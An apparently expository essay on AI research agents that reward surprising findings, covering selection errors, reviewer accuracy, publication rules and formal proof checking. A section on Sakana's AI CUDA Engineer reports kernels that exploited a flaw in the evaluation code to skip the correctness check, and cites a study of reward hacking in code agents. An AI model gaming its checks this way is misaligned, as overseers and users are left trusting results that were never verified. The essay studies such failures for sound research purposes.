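AutoDiscovery tests whether the dataset supports a hypothesis, so "unsupported" can be an accurate answer even when the effect exists. Reading that answer as "false" is a mistake, and the program makes this mistake more likely by asking the model whether the hypothesis is true or false.

### Updating beliefs during the search

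The original program also rewards the same discovery more than once. If it finds that a painkiller raises cholesterol in women, it should not be very surprising that the drug also raises cholesterol in women over 50. But the program prompts the model for its initial belief without including the first result, so the second result can earn a full reward.

*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by first showing the model the 25 most similar hypotheses that the program has already tested, along with their results. In runs of 200 hypotheses, this reduced the number of surprises by 37%, from about 85 to 53. It removed more than half of the original surprises but added some new ones.

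Human experts agreed that the problem was real but identified fewer cases. Neuroscientists thought that earlier results would have been informative about 13 of 44 supposed surprises, and social scientists thought the same of 8 of 32.

Changing only the reward did not increase the number of hypotheses that stayed surprising once the model was given the earlier results. The program still chose at random among the ideas the model had proposed within a branch. Agarwal and colleagues therefore made it skip ideas if earlier results had already substantially changed the model's belief in them, and prefer ideas unlike those it had tested. They also removed near-duplicates during the search instead of afterwards. Together, these changes produced 31% more hypotheses that stayed surprising, or about 41 extra in a run of 500.

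The follow-up calls the surprises that disappeared "spurious", meaning that earlier results already implied them, not that they were false. A fluke about March birthdays would still count as a surprise if nothing else in the run resembled it. The new search could raise the share of surprises that are false, because it favors isolated hypotheses over ones that earlier results support.

Early errors can also distort what counts as surprising later. If the program wrongly concludes that a painkiller lowers cholesterol, the model will expect similar drugs to do the same. A correct result showing that they do not will then be rewarded as surprising, while a false result suggesting that they do will seem ordinary. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method may discourage the program from returning to a claim when stronger or conflicting evidence appears, and that less controlled research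 will need better verification.

The follow-up also measures surprise by comparing the model's answers before and after a result, without averaging them. This measure is easier to interpret but lacks the original method's shrinkage. If new evidence tends to override the model's earlier answers, as in the test about health and lifespan, one lucky result can count as a very large surprise.

### The noisy television

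Researchers met a similar problem in earlier work on artificial curiosity. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) traces it to programs that were rewarded whenever their predictions were wrong. This reward encourages a program to explore places it does not understand yet, but also to watch random noise, which it can never learn to predict.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent change the channel. The agent was rewarded for prediction errors, and each new picture was random, so changing the channel kept producing rewards. Agents learned to reach the goal much more slowly with the television than without it.

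One remedy is to reward learning progress, meaning how much an agent's predictions improve. The agent may be bad at predicting both a new room and a noisy television, but only its predictions about the room will get better. However, this improvement is hard to measure reliably. Amayuelas and colleagues describe a system called WorldLLM in which rewarding learning progress worked less well than rewarding prediction errors, because of problems estimating progress.

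In principle, Bayesian surprise should also avoid the trap. Once you are sure that a coin is fair, another toss may be hard to predict, but it will not change your beliefs about the coin. This protection fails in AutoDiscovery because the program can always test a new hypothesis. If the hospital records 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient, any two of them define four subgroups, which makes 760 subgroups to test. If a drug has no effect in any of them, about 38 will still show a significant result at a threshold of 1 in 20, and each of those results can produce a new change in belief.

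An ideal observer would allow for the number of subgroups and hardly change its beliefs, but a language model that sees one result at a time may treat each fluke as a discovery. Unlike the television's pictures, the noise in a dataset stays the same each time the program looks, so a better reward would depend on predictions about data the search has not used.

### How rewards can spread bad methods

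A reward can also change the methods that people or programs use, even if nobody intends to produce errors. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath showed this in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) by simulating competing laboratories that tested hypotheses and published their positive results. Laboratories that put more effort into each study had fewer false positives but completed fewer studies. The most productive laboratories were the most likely to have their methods copied, with small random changes.

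In the simulation, effort (e) and power determined the false-positive rate (α):

α = power / [1 + (1 − power) × e]

With power held at 80%, the false-positive rate is 5% at an effort of 75 and 67% at the minimum effort of 1. If one hypothesis in ten is true, this drop in effort raises the false share of positive results from 36% to 88%.

Over the generations, effort fell and the share of false findings rose. Careless laboratories published more, so more of the next generation copied them, even though no laboratory cheated or chose to become careless. When some laboratories repeated earlier studies and those whose findings failed were penalized, the decline in effort slowed but did not stop.

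Something similar could happen to research agents, although the simulation rewarded output instead of surprise and its laboratories are much simpler than real ones. A developer might try 20 sets of instructions, keep the one that produces the most surprises and write 20 variations of it. Instructions that encourage analyzing small subgroups or checking results quickly may be kept because they produce more flukes. Human methods spread over years as students set up their own laboratories, whereas a developer could run many rounds of selection in a day.

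AutoDiscovery's search changes which hypotheses it tests, but it does not rewrite its own instructions, and the underlying model stays the same from one run to the next. The risk is greater in systems that keep and modify the highest-scoring programs.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system of that kind, the AI CUDA Engineer. It wrote kernels, small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. Language models proposed versions of each kernel, and an evolutionary search kept the best ones to build on. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), Sakana reported speeds as high as 10 to 100 times those of PyTorch, the standard software.

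Some of these kernels had bypassed the correctness check. An outside programmer who tried them reported the problem, and Sakana confirmed it on 22 February in a post that Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) reproduces. The system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let it skip the correctness check "in a number of cases". *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) adds that outside tests had failed to confirm the claimed speedups.

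The system optimized for speed instead of surprise, but errors tended to be among the most striking scores for the same reason. A correct kernel can only be as fast as the hardware allows, whereas one that skips the calculation can be much faster. Once the search found the flaw, kernels that used it could beat correct ones and become the starting point for new versions. Some of the reported improvements were real, so the flaw does not show that the whole approach failed. But no one could tell from the size of a speedup which kernels were correct.

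Rerunning a test can expose a statistical fluke, but it would not have helped in this case because the same faulty check would have passed the same faulty kernel every time. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies this kind of failure in thousands of attempts by AI agents to improve graphics-chip kernels and other algorithms. It uses a separate set of realistic tasks for the final evaluation to detect when an agent's score rises without any improvement in the work it was supposed to do.

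## Can reviewers tell a surprising truth from a surprising error?

Selecting for surprise would do little harm if a reviewer could remove the errors afterwards, but the reviewer would have to be very good. In the example with 500 expected and 500 surprising hypotheses, the agent reported about 44 surprising findings, of which 20 were true and 24 false. Only 6% of the expected findings were false. To make the surprising findings as reliable, a reviewer who keeps 16 of the 20 true ones can accept only one false one. The reviewer therefore has to catch about 96% of the errors while rejecting no more than a fifth of the true findings.

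Researchers have tested how well people and AI systems judge hypotheses before an experiment, findings after publication, and analyses whose data and code they can inspect.

### Judging a hypothesis before anyone tests it

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses about their own research topics. They collected 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and gave 26 language models each paper's background and research question, but not its hypotheses. Each participating author rated five of the resulting hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to pursue them. The study received 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. Bao and colleagues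 did not test the hypotheses, so the ratings show what experts believe but not how often those beliefs are right.

Bao and colleagues found that scientists tended to rate AI hypotheses as more novel but less likely to be true when the hypotheses differed more from the author's own. They scored similarity on a scale where 1 means the same. When similarity rose by 0.1, the probability rating rose by about 0.34 points and the novelty rating fell by about 0.32. They do not report the direct correlation between the novelty and probability ratings.

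The other result suggests that the link is weak overall. Bao and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would call more novel, and it was right 62% to 66% of the time, depending on the field. When they used the same model to predict which hypothesis the scientist would call more probable, it was right 44% to 53% of the time, which is close to chance. If novel hypotheses usually seemed improbable, it should have been wrong much more often than right. The evidence is rough because the model often misjudged novelty too, but it is a reason not to treat novelty as a stand-in for surprise.

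When considering what to work on, the scientists cared most about probability. Each extra point of rated probability raised their willingness to pursue a hypothesis by 0.31 points, compared with 0.12 for novelty, so a hypothesis that seemed one point less probable had to seem about two and a half points more novel to be equally attractive. Scientists with this preference might resist selecting for surprise, but they may be less cautious about what they read and share, because reading a striking result takes minutes while a research project can take months.

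### AI judges

AI judges did not reproduce the scientists' ratings well. Bao and colleagues gave three models from 2025 the same instructions as the scientists. The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35 on any question, so the models' ratings accounted for at most 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Telling the models to use extreme scores where appropriate barely changed this.

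The models did somewhat better when they compared two hypotheses directly. About 60% of the time, they picked the one the scientist thought more probable, but their choices changed when Bao and colleagues reworded the question without changing its meaning. Human reviewers are not very consistent either. In reviews of 26,731 conference submissions, when one reviewer preferred one of two papers, another reviewer agreed only 61% of the time.

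The judges also scored AI-generated hypotheses higher for novelty than the authors' own. DeepSeek R1's average scores were 7.3 and 6.2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's were 6.7 and 4.4. If a research agent's developer uses such a judge to pick the most novel ideas, an idea's high score may partly reflect that a language model wrote it.

Perplexity, an automatic measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, did no better. Four models' perplexity scores for the same hypotheses correlated strongly with one another (0.84 to 0.94) but almost not at all with the scientists' novelty ratings. High perplexity scores from several models are therefore weak evidence that a scientist would find a hypothesis new.

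### "No effect" as a hypothesis

A good reviewer of a surprising finding has to consider that there may be no effect. Language models rarely propose this. Bao and colleagues found that authors predicted no effect in 0.8% of papers, while nearly every model did so in fewer than 0.4%. In about nine out of ten cases where the authors had predicted no effect, none of the models did.

In one example, political scientists predicted that six months of changes to people's social media feeds would not affect their hostility towards the opposing party, because it comes from stable identities. Given the same background, GPT-4o predicted that more opposing content would reduce hostility. OpenAI's o3 predicted that such content would reduce hostility among weak partisans and increase it among strong ones.

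The models were instructed to be creative and to propose "publishable, novel, and feasible" hypotheses, which may explain part of the gap. A model that seldom proposes "no effect" might also recognise it well when a user raises the possibility. But an agent reviewing its own results alone would have to think of it unprompted.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Experts rating an idea can badly misjudge how it will turn out. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for improving language models through better prompts. They randomly assigned each researcher an idea from either a human expert or an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had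 come from.

Si and colleagues already had reviewers' ratings of the same ideas from before the experiments, on the same scale of 1 to 10:

| Rating | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

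Ratings of the AI ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas on all four measures. Effectiveness is the closest of the four to a test of truth, because reviewers first predicted whether a method would work and later saw whether it had. They expected the AI ideas to work better than the human ideas by 1.2 points, but afterwards rated them 0.7 points worse. With only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance, but the predicted advantage did not appear.

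The winner's curse cannot explain this fall, since Si and colleagues did not choose the ideas for their high ratings. Poor execution probably doesn't explain it either. Reviewers thought the researchers had followed both kinds of idea equally faithfully and written equally good code, although the researchers spent fewer hours on the AI ideas (94 versus 113).

The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed a method would work and judged how interesting that would be. One wrote of an AI idea, "This is pretty hard to predict." Afterwards, they could see that some methods hardly improved on simple alternatives, cost too much to run or lacked a comparison with earlier work. Some AI ideas had also looked better because they included ambitious studies with native speakers or other experts. In six projects, the researchers replaced these studies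 with automatic scoring to save time and money, but leaving out those six projects did not change the conclusions.

Ratings before the experiments were mostly poor predictors of ratings afterwards. For the AI ideas, the two sets of excitement ratings had a moderate negative correlation, so proposals rated more exciting tended to become papers rated less exciting. With only 24 AI ideas, this could be chance, but we would expect the same pattern if reviewers were most excited by overoptimistic proposals.

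Newer models may produce better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in 2024. The reviewers' difficulty in judging proposals is less likely to have gone away, because even a more persuasive proposal contains no results.

### Forecasting which findings will replicate

People do better when they can see a published finding's results. The SCORE programme tested two ways of forecasting whether findings would replicate. In repliCATS, groups discussed each claim and estimated the chance that it would replicate. In Replication Markets, people traded bets on whether it would. About half of the papers replicated. According to the Center for Open Science, the forecasts were right 76% and 78% of the time, respectively. Each figure uses the measure on which that method did best, so both may slightly overstate accuracy.

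A reviewer of that quality would remove many of the errors among the 44 surprising findings, but not all of them. If the reviewer were right about 76% of the true findings and 76% of the false ones, about 15 of the 20 true findings and six of the 24 false ones would pass. The false share would fall from 54% to 27%, whereas replication cuts it to 7%.

Even 27% may be too optimistic, because a forecaster can be right most of the time without telling surprising truths from surprising errors. Suppose 75 of 100 expected findings would replicate, but only 25 of 100 surprising ones. Half of the 200 would then replicate, as in SCORE. A forecaster who predicts success for every expected finding and failure for every surprising one would be right 75% of the time. But this forecaster would reject all 25 surprising truths along with the 75 surprising errors, so the forecasts wouldn't help someone who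 has already selected only surprising findings.

Real forecasters probably use more than plausibility. In the 2015 psychology project, where the gap between the less and more surprising halves was smaller (46% against 26%), the same rule would be right only 60% of the time. The forecasters in SCORE may have done better by also considering sample size or the strength of the original evidence. To find out how much of their skill applies to surprising findings, someone would have to calculate their accuracy on those findings alone.

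Such clues are less useful when an agent has searched for its results. A forecaster who trusts a very low p-value would have trusted many of the contradictory reports from the agents with opposing beliefs.

SCORE also tested three automated forecasting methods, including a betting market among bots. None worked consistently, which the Center for Open Science sees as a reason to be cautious about earlier successes with such methods. The programme began in 2019, so this is weak evidence about how well current language models would do.

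### Checking the data and code

Reviewers can find more errors if they have the data and code. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised experiment with 288 researchers in 103 teams, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science paper, look for errors in the code and data, and propose two robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a result depends on a particular choice).

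Some teams worked without AI, and some used ChatGPT however they liked. In the AI-led teams, ChatGPT did the work. People in those teams could not read the paper, data or code themselves and passed everything through the chatbot.

| Result | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the published results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
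| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Brodeur and colleagues counted an error as major if it could affect the paper's claims, for example by changing one of the main variables. Teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams, although both groups reproduced the results almost equally well. The differences in minor errors found between teams without AI and the AI-assisted and AI-led teams could be due to chance. AI-led teams did not raise significantly more false alarms than the others, so their main weakness was missing real errors.

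The experiment used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, so its figures for AI-led teams are now out of date. Current agents can open the files, run the code and correct their own mistakes without a person relaying messages. Brodeur and colleagues describe the 37% as a lower limit on what an autonomous system could do.

The AI-assisted teams' results are a more lasting warning because they show that reproducing a result and finding its errors are different skills. If a program merges two datasets incorrectly, rerunning it will still give the published number, so someone who asks an agent to "verify" the finding may learn only that the number can be reproduced. The experiment did not establish why AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors. People may have read the code less closely when ChatGPT was available. Teams with more AI experience seemed to find errors faster, but there were too few of these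 teams to be sure.

Careful checking is affordable only for the selected results. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce one study at ten leading economics journals. At that price, checking all 1,000 of the hospital agent's results would cost about $365,000, compared with about $3,650 for the top ten. Errors are concentrated in the top ten, so checking those results would be worth the money even if reviewers missed some of the errors.

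### What only the record of the search reveals

A reader of a finished report can judge whether the method suits the question, whether the sample is large enough, and whether an effect is too large to be plausible. With the data and code, the reader can also rerun the analysis and look for bugs. Published research often does not allow this. SCORE researchers found available data for only 24% of 600 papers. Among the papers they tested, 77% reproduced precisely when the original authors had shared both data and code, compared with 11% when the SCORE researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

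Even a skilled reviewer can't tell how many hypotheses an agent tested if the report leaves that out. Suppose two agents each report that bad sleepers catch more colds, with a p-value of 0.01. One tested only that hypothesis, while the other tested 100 and reported the one with the lowest p-value. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the first agent would get a p-value this low 1 time in 100, and the second would get at least one about 63 times in 100. The two reports could be identical, including the data and code for the reported analysis, so a reviewer would have no basis for accepting one and rejecting the other.

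Reviewers could tell a surprising truth from a surprising error at once if they had the full record of the research. It would show how many hypotheses and analyses each agent tried, which results it set aside, and whether it chose the analysis before or after seeing the outcome. Reviewers could also see whether other reasonable analyses of the same question agreed. A reported link between poor sleep and colds would look fairly typical if 90 of 100 such analyses found it, but would look like a lucky choice if only three did. Luo and colleagues used a language model to detect selection in AI-written papers, and it did better when it had logs and code.

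The record has to cover every run. If a researcher starts the agent five times and shares only the log of the most exciting run, that log can be accurate and still omit most of the search. Even a complete record will not expose an error that every analysis shares, such as missing answers about sleep that the hospital's software recorded as zero hours. Inspecting the raw data or repeating the test at a hospital that uses different software might reveal the mistake.

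## When does a surprising finding deserve to be rewarded?

A hospital that ignored every surprising finding would make few mistakes but learn very little. If the agent correctly reports that smokers have more lung disease, no doctor changes a prescription, but a correct report that a common painkiller raises cholesterol may change thousands. In the example with 500 expected and 500 surprising hypotheses, discarding all the surprising findings would remove 24 errors but also 20 true findings, which are probably the ones the hospital most needed.

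### Results that change decisions

*Which Findings Should Be Published?* (Frankel and Kasy, 2022) turned this argument into a mathematical model. A journal receives a study with an estimate and a standard error. If the journal publishes it, the public updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem and picks the best policy. Otherwise the public never hears of the study and keeps its default policy. Publishing has a downside in the model, which can represent the attention it takes away from other studies. A result that leaves the policy unchanged has no benefit to outweigh that downside, so the journal should reject it. If a higher true value always calls for more of the policy, the journal should publish only estimates that are high enough or low enough.

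In one version, the public sets the policy at its best guess of the true value, and its loss is the square of the error. If the prior is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the journal should publish an estimate x with standard error s when

|x − μ| ≥ (1 + s²/σ²) × √c

where c is the cost of publishing. Put another way, the estimate must differ from the prior mean by at least √c after shrinkage.

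Take the diets again, which lower blood pressure by 3 points on average with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose a finding is worth readers' attention if it moves their best guess by two points. A study with a standard error of 1 then qualifies if it estimates a fall of at least 5.5 points. A study with a standard error of 4 needs at least 13. (Very low estimates qualify too.)

Statistical significance is a poor guide to which surprising findings deserve a reward. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an estimate of 4 with a standard error of 1 moves the best guess by 2. An estimate of 40 with a standard error of 10 is equally significant but moves it by only 0.4.

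The model supports rewarding Bayesian surprise if the calculation properly accounts for the noise in each study. Sorting an agent's results by effect size is very different, and so is AutoDiscovery's reward, which doesn't adjust automatically for sample size. The standard error has to cover bias and bugs as well as chance. Frankel and Kasy point out that the real uncertainty can be larger than a study reports.

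They also proved that any rule that chooses which findings to publish based on their estimates biases the published record. Suppose a diet truly lowers blood pressure by 5 points, and many teams study it with a standard error of 4. The few estimates surprising enough to be published will average about 13. The rule works well for readers who know the prior and use it to shrink published estimates, which here brings 13 back to 5. It works badly for readers who take 13 at face value or simply average what journals print.

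Kasy (2021), in *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands*, discusses the conflict between valid inference and useful findings, and considers a publishing system in which different outlets serve different purposes. Research agents make such a system easier to implement. Frankel and Kasy say that publishing every result, or better still all the raw data, would be best if it cost nothing. An agent can come close to this by storing everything it tried and highlighting a few results. In an American Economic Association article, Frankel saw a benefit in highlighting surprising studies if a gatekeeper must decide "where to focus our attention".

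Some dull results also deserve attention. When Frankel and Kasy added a second period to their model, in which new, noisy information arrives, publishing a precise null result became worthwhile because it prevents later mistakes. If a hospital already has a precise estimate that a painkiller does nothing to cholesterol, it is less likely to be misled by a striking effect in 80 patients next year.

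However, the model leaves out how researchers respond to the rule. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) accepts that publishing the most surprising results is best when incentives are ignored, but shows that the best rule changes once research is costly to the researcher and researchers can manipulate results. An agent that fits 100 models and reports the most striking one has the same effect as a manipulator, even if nobody intended it. The reported standard error is calculated as if the agent had run only one analysis, so the journal's calculation uses the wrong number.

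### Do surprising papers have more impact?

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, analysed tens of millions of research papers and patents in the life sciences, the physical sciences and technology. Their model predicted which keywords would appear together and which journals a paper would cite. Papers and patents with combinations that the model rated as unlikely were more likely to be among the top 10% by citations.

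This is good evidence that unusual combinations attract attention, and they may well open new lines of work, but it is weak evidence about surprising findings. The measure counts a paper that applies a method from geology to heart disease as surprising whatever the paper finds, so it is closer to a measure of what we have called novelty.

Impact does not measure truth either. In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's sample, the papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* uses expected citations to judge ideas, but warns that citations depend on the field and on social dynamics and miss other kinds of scientific value.

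### What to check and what to believe

Much of the disagreement about surprise disappears if we separate deciding what to check next from deciding what to believe now. A claim can be well worth checking even if it is probably false.

If a check never makes mistakes, and the hospital would otherwise ignore the claim, checking pays when

probability that the claim is true × value if true > cost of checking

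Suppose the agent reports that giving a common pill in the evening instead of the morning shortens hospital stays. After seeing the result, doctors think the claim has a 10% chance of being true. If it is true, switching would save the hospital $1 million. Switching costs $300,000 in staff time whether or not the claim is true, so a true claim is worth a net $700,000. Testing the claim on another hospital's records costs $20,000.

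Switching immediately would lose $200,000 on average. A perfect check would be worth 10% of $700,000, or $70,000, which is well above its cost. A realistic check, with 80% power and a threshold of 1 in 20, is worth less because it misses some true claims and passes some false ones, but it still pays. Here are the average gains for claims with different chances of being true:

| Chance that the claim is true | Switch without checking | Check, and switch only if it passes |
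|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$280,000 | −$23,500 |
| 10% | −$200,000 | +$22,500 |
| 50% | +$200,000 | +$252,500 |
| 95% | +$650,000 | +$511,250 |

The hospital should ignore the 2% claim and check the 10% one. With these figures, checking is the best choice when a claim has between about a 6% and a 62% chance of being true. The hospital should ignore claims below that range and switch without checking for claims above it. If the 10% claim passes the check, its chance of being true rises to 64%, which is enough to justify the switch but still leaves more than a one in three chance that it is false.

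The hospital should act on the 95% claim without checking it. Even if the claim failed the test, it would still be about 80% likely to be true, so the hospital would switch anyway and the $20,000 would be wasted. The argument for surprise also applies to the budget for checking.

The surprising findings in our running example were 46% likely to be true, so they are well worth checking but too uncertain to announce. The value of a check also depends on the $1 million saving, which is itself an estimate and, because of the winner's curse, probably too high. If the true saving is closer to $400,000, the 10% claim isn't worth checking, because even if it passed, it would not justify spending $300,000 on the switch.

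### Cheap and sound checks

How long it takes to check a finding, and how reliable the check is, vary widely between fields. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compare mathematics with the search for new materials in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, accepts a proof or returns an error within seconds. A simulation of whether a material is stable takes hours and gives only indirect evidence. Making the material can take months, and someone then has to interpret the measurements.

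A low prior does no harm if no false claim can pass the check, as when you check the factors of a large number by multiplying them. If the check is also easy to run, you can test claims that have a one in 1,000 chance of being true and rank the ones that pass by how surprising they are.

In a large-scale example from mathematics, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the release covered about 9% of them. OpenAI estimated in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an average result took as much computing as three hours of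 ChatGPT Pro thinking.

If a drug company tried 4,000 analyses and published the best 9%, we would distrust every published result. OpenAI's papers differ in that about 45% of them came with code for the proof assistant Lean. If a proof has to be valid to pass Lean's check, none of the proofs that pass are false, however many were attempted.

Human referees can miss errors. If all of the roughly 3,600 unsuccessful attempts had produced plausible but wrong proofs and referees had caught 95% of them, about 180 wrong proofs would have joined the 372 good results, making about a third of the total false. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* limits its collection of unsolved problems to those whose solutions a program can check, because judging written proofs is slow and error-prone even for people.

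OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code. Three withdrawals among some 400 papers without such code is a low rate, but mathematicians had only a day to read them, so we can't infer from it how many errors remain.

Selection can still mislead people about the model even when every proof is correct. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten old problems, each solved for less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that it had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Ten correct proofs are much stronger evidence that the model will solve the next problem if it tried ten problems than if it tried 1,000. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives this as one reason for using a fixed set of problems, which supplies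 a "denominator". For the October release, OpenAI also published figures on attempted problems.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper's title. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A Lean version that covers all "natural numbers" is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

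A mistake that makes a formal statement false is fairly harmless, because no proof of it will pass. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. If someone defines a kind of object so badly that no such object exists, any theorem about "all" such objects is automatically true, and Lean will correctly accept a proof from which we learn nothing.

Reading the statement can be hard. Another AI system has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. According to the Xena blog, the meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked some of the most intricate ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

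Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. The main proof may be correct, but a reader cannot rely on Lean for it. Someone also has to run the code, which can be a large job. The blogger had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores to run Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean has also had a bug that could let a false proof through, so the chance of error is tiny but not zero.

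These remaining checks are much easier than searching hundreds of pages of argument for a subtle mistake. But a mathematician who picks out the most startling titles should first compare each title with its formal statement, because the two might still not match.

### When the expected answer is wrong

A surprising answer sometimes shows that people's expectations were wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. The answers were numbers that nobody could guess, and as far as the researchers knew, none was publicly available. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and tools for running code, solved 49 of the 50 problems for an average of under $3 each.

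Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of the model's answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with the model's answer.

How much to trust a surprising answer therefore depends on how accurate the system is compared with the people who disagree with it. Suppose the experts' solutions are wrong 6% of the time. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, the experts are wrong in about three quarters of their disagreements with it. If a model is wrong 46% of the time, as the weaker DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was on these problems, the experts are wrong in only about one in eight. A reviewer could therefore reasonably side with the experts by default when checking the weaker model, but would usually be wrong to do so with the stronger one.

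Still, the researchers rechecked the disputed calculations before accepting the model's answers, which is possible when a problem has one definite answer. An analysis of hospital records has no answer key, and two defensible analyses may give different results. Rechecking only the disagreements would also miss any mistake that a model and an expert share, although they are unlikely to reach the same unguessable wrong number unless both took it from the same source. Answer keys have caused problems elsewhere too. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts regraded leading physics benchmarks and found broken evaluations.

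### The cost of too much caution

In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which crystallographers believed no crystal could produce. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years. The theorem ruling out five-fold symmetry was correct for crystals whose structure repeats at regular intervals, but Shechtman had found one whose structure does not. He received the Nobel Prize in 2011. A rule of discarding findings with very low priors would have thrown out his result, when checking it only required another measurement.

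Bisht and colleagues, who tell this story, think a language model would probably have dismissed the pattern too, because it learns what researchers in a field already believe. They cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs in which the agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised their conclusions after a refutation in only 26%. Agents can also give up too easily. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra rejected two of the solvable physics problems as impossible.

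AI systems may also propose too narrow a range of hypotheses. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models papers from materials science and biology, asked for new hypotheses that would extend the work, and scored how many effectively different ideas each set contained. In materials science, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to 2.9 different ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. In biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. A laboratory that consults several models will get less variety than it might expect. The experiment did not test whether any of the hypotheses were true, and a wider range would include more bad ideas as well as more good ones.

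Human research that uses AI shows signs of narrowing. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans analysed about 41 million papers from four decades of natural science. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a nearly 5% narrower range of topics, and researchers who built on it engaged with one another 22% less. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a summary of this work, concludes that science needs AI systems "tuned to surprise".

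The proposed remedy only partly addresses the stated cause of the narrowing of research. The summary attributes the narrowing to researchers moving towards topics with plentiful data, and much of the period predates language models. A system that searches the same large databases for surprising findings would still miss the neglected topics, and would add false positives on the popular ones. Collecting data on a question that nobody has studied could broaden research without lowering the standard of evidence.

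## How can the errors let through by selection be measured?

An agent's average accuracy can look good while most of the findings that people read are wrong. In the example with 500 expected and 500 surprising hypotheses, the agent judges 91% of the hypotheses correctly, counting the false ones it rejects, and a developer could honestly advertise that figure. In the same run, 86% of all the agent's findings are true, but only 46% of the surprising ones are.

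Published figures are often averages of this kind. Kosmos is an AI system that spends up to 12 hours analysing a dataset and reading papers. *Kosmos* (2025) reports that independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in its reports accurate. That average counts routine statements and startling discoveries equally, so the errors could be concentrated among the discoveries. *When AI Does Science* (2025), an outside test of Kosmos in radiation biology, reports one well-supported discovery, one plausible lead and one false result. One false result in three is compatible with an underlying error rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

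A better measure is the fraction of the agent's findings that are false at each level of surprise. People who have not seen the results set these levels by rating how probable each hypothesis is. The hard part is knowing which findings are false. Researchers can create data with known effects, remove the effects from real data, or check a sample of findings on new data.

### Planting known effects

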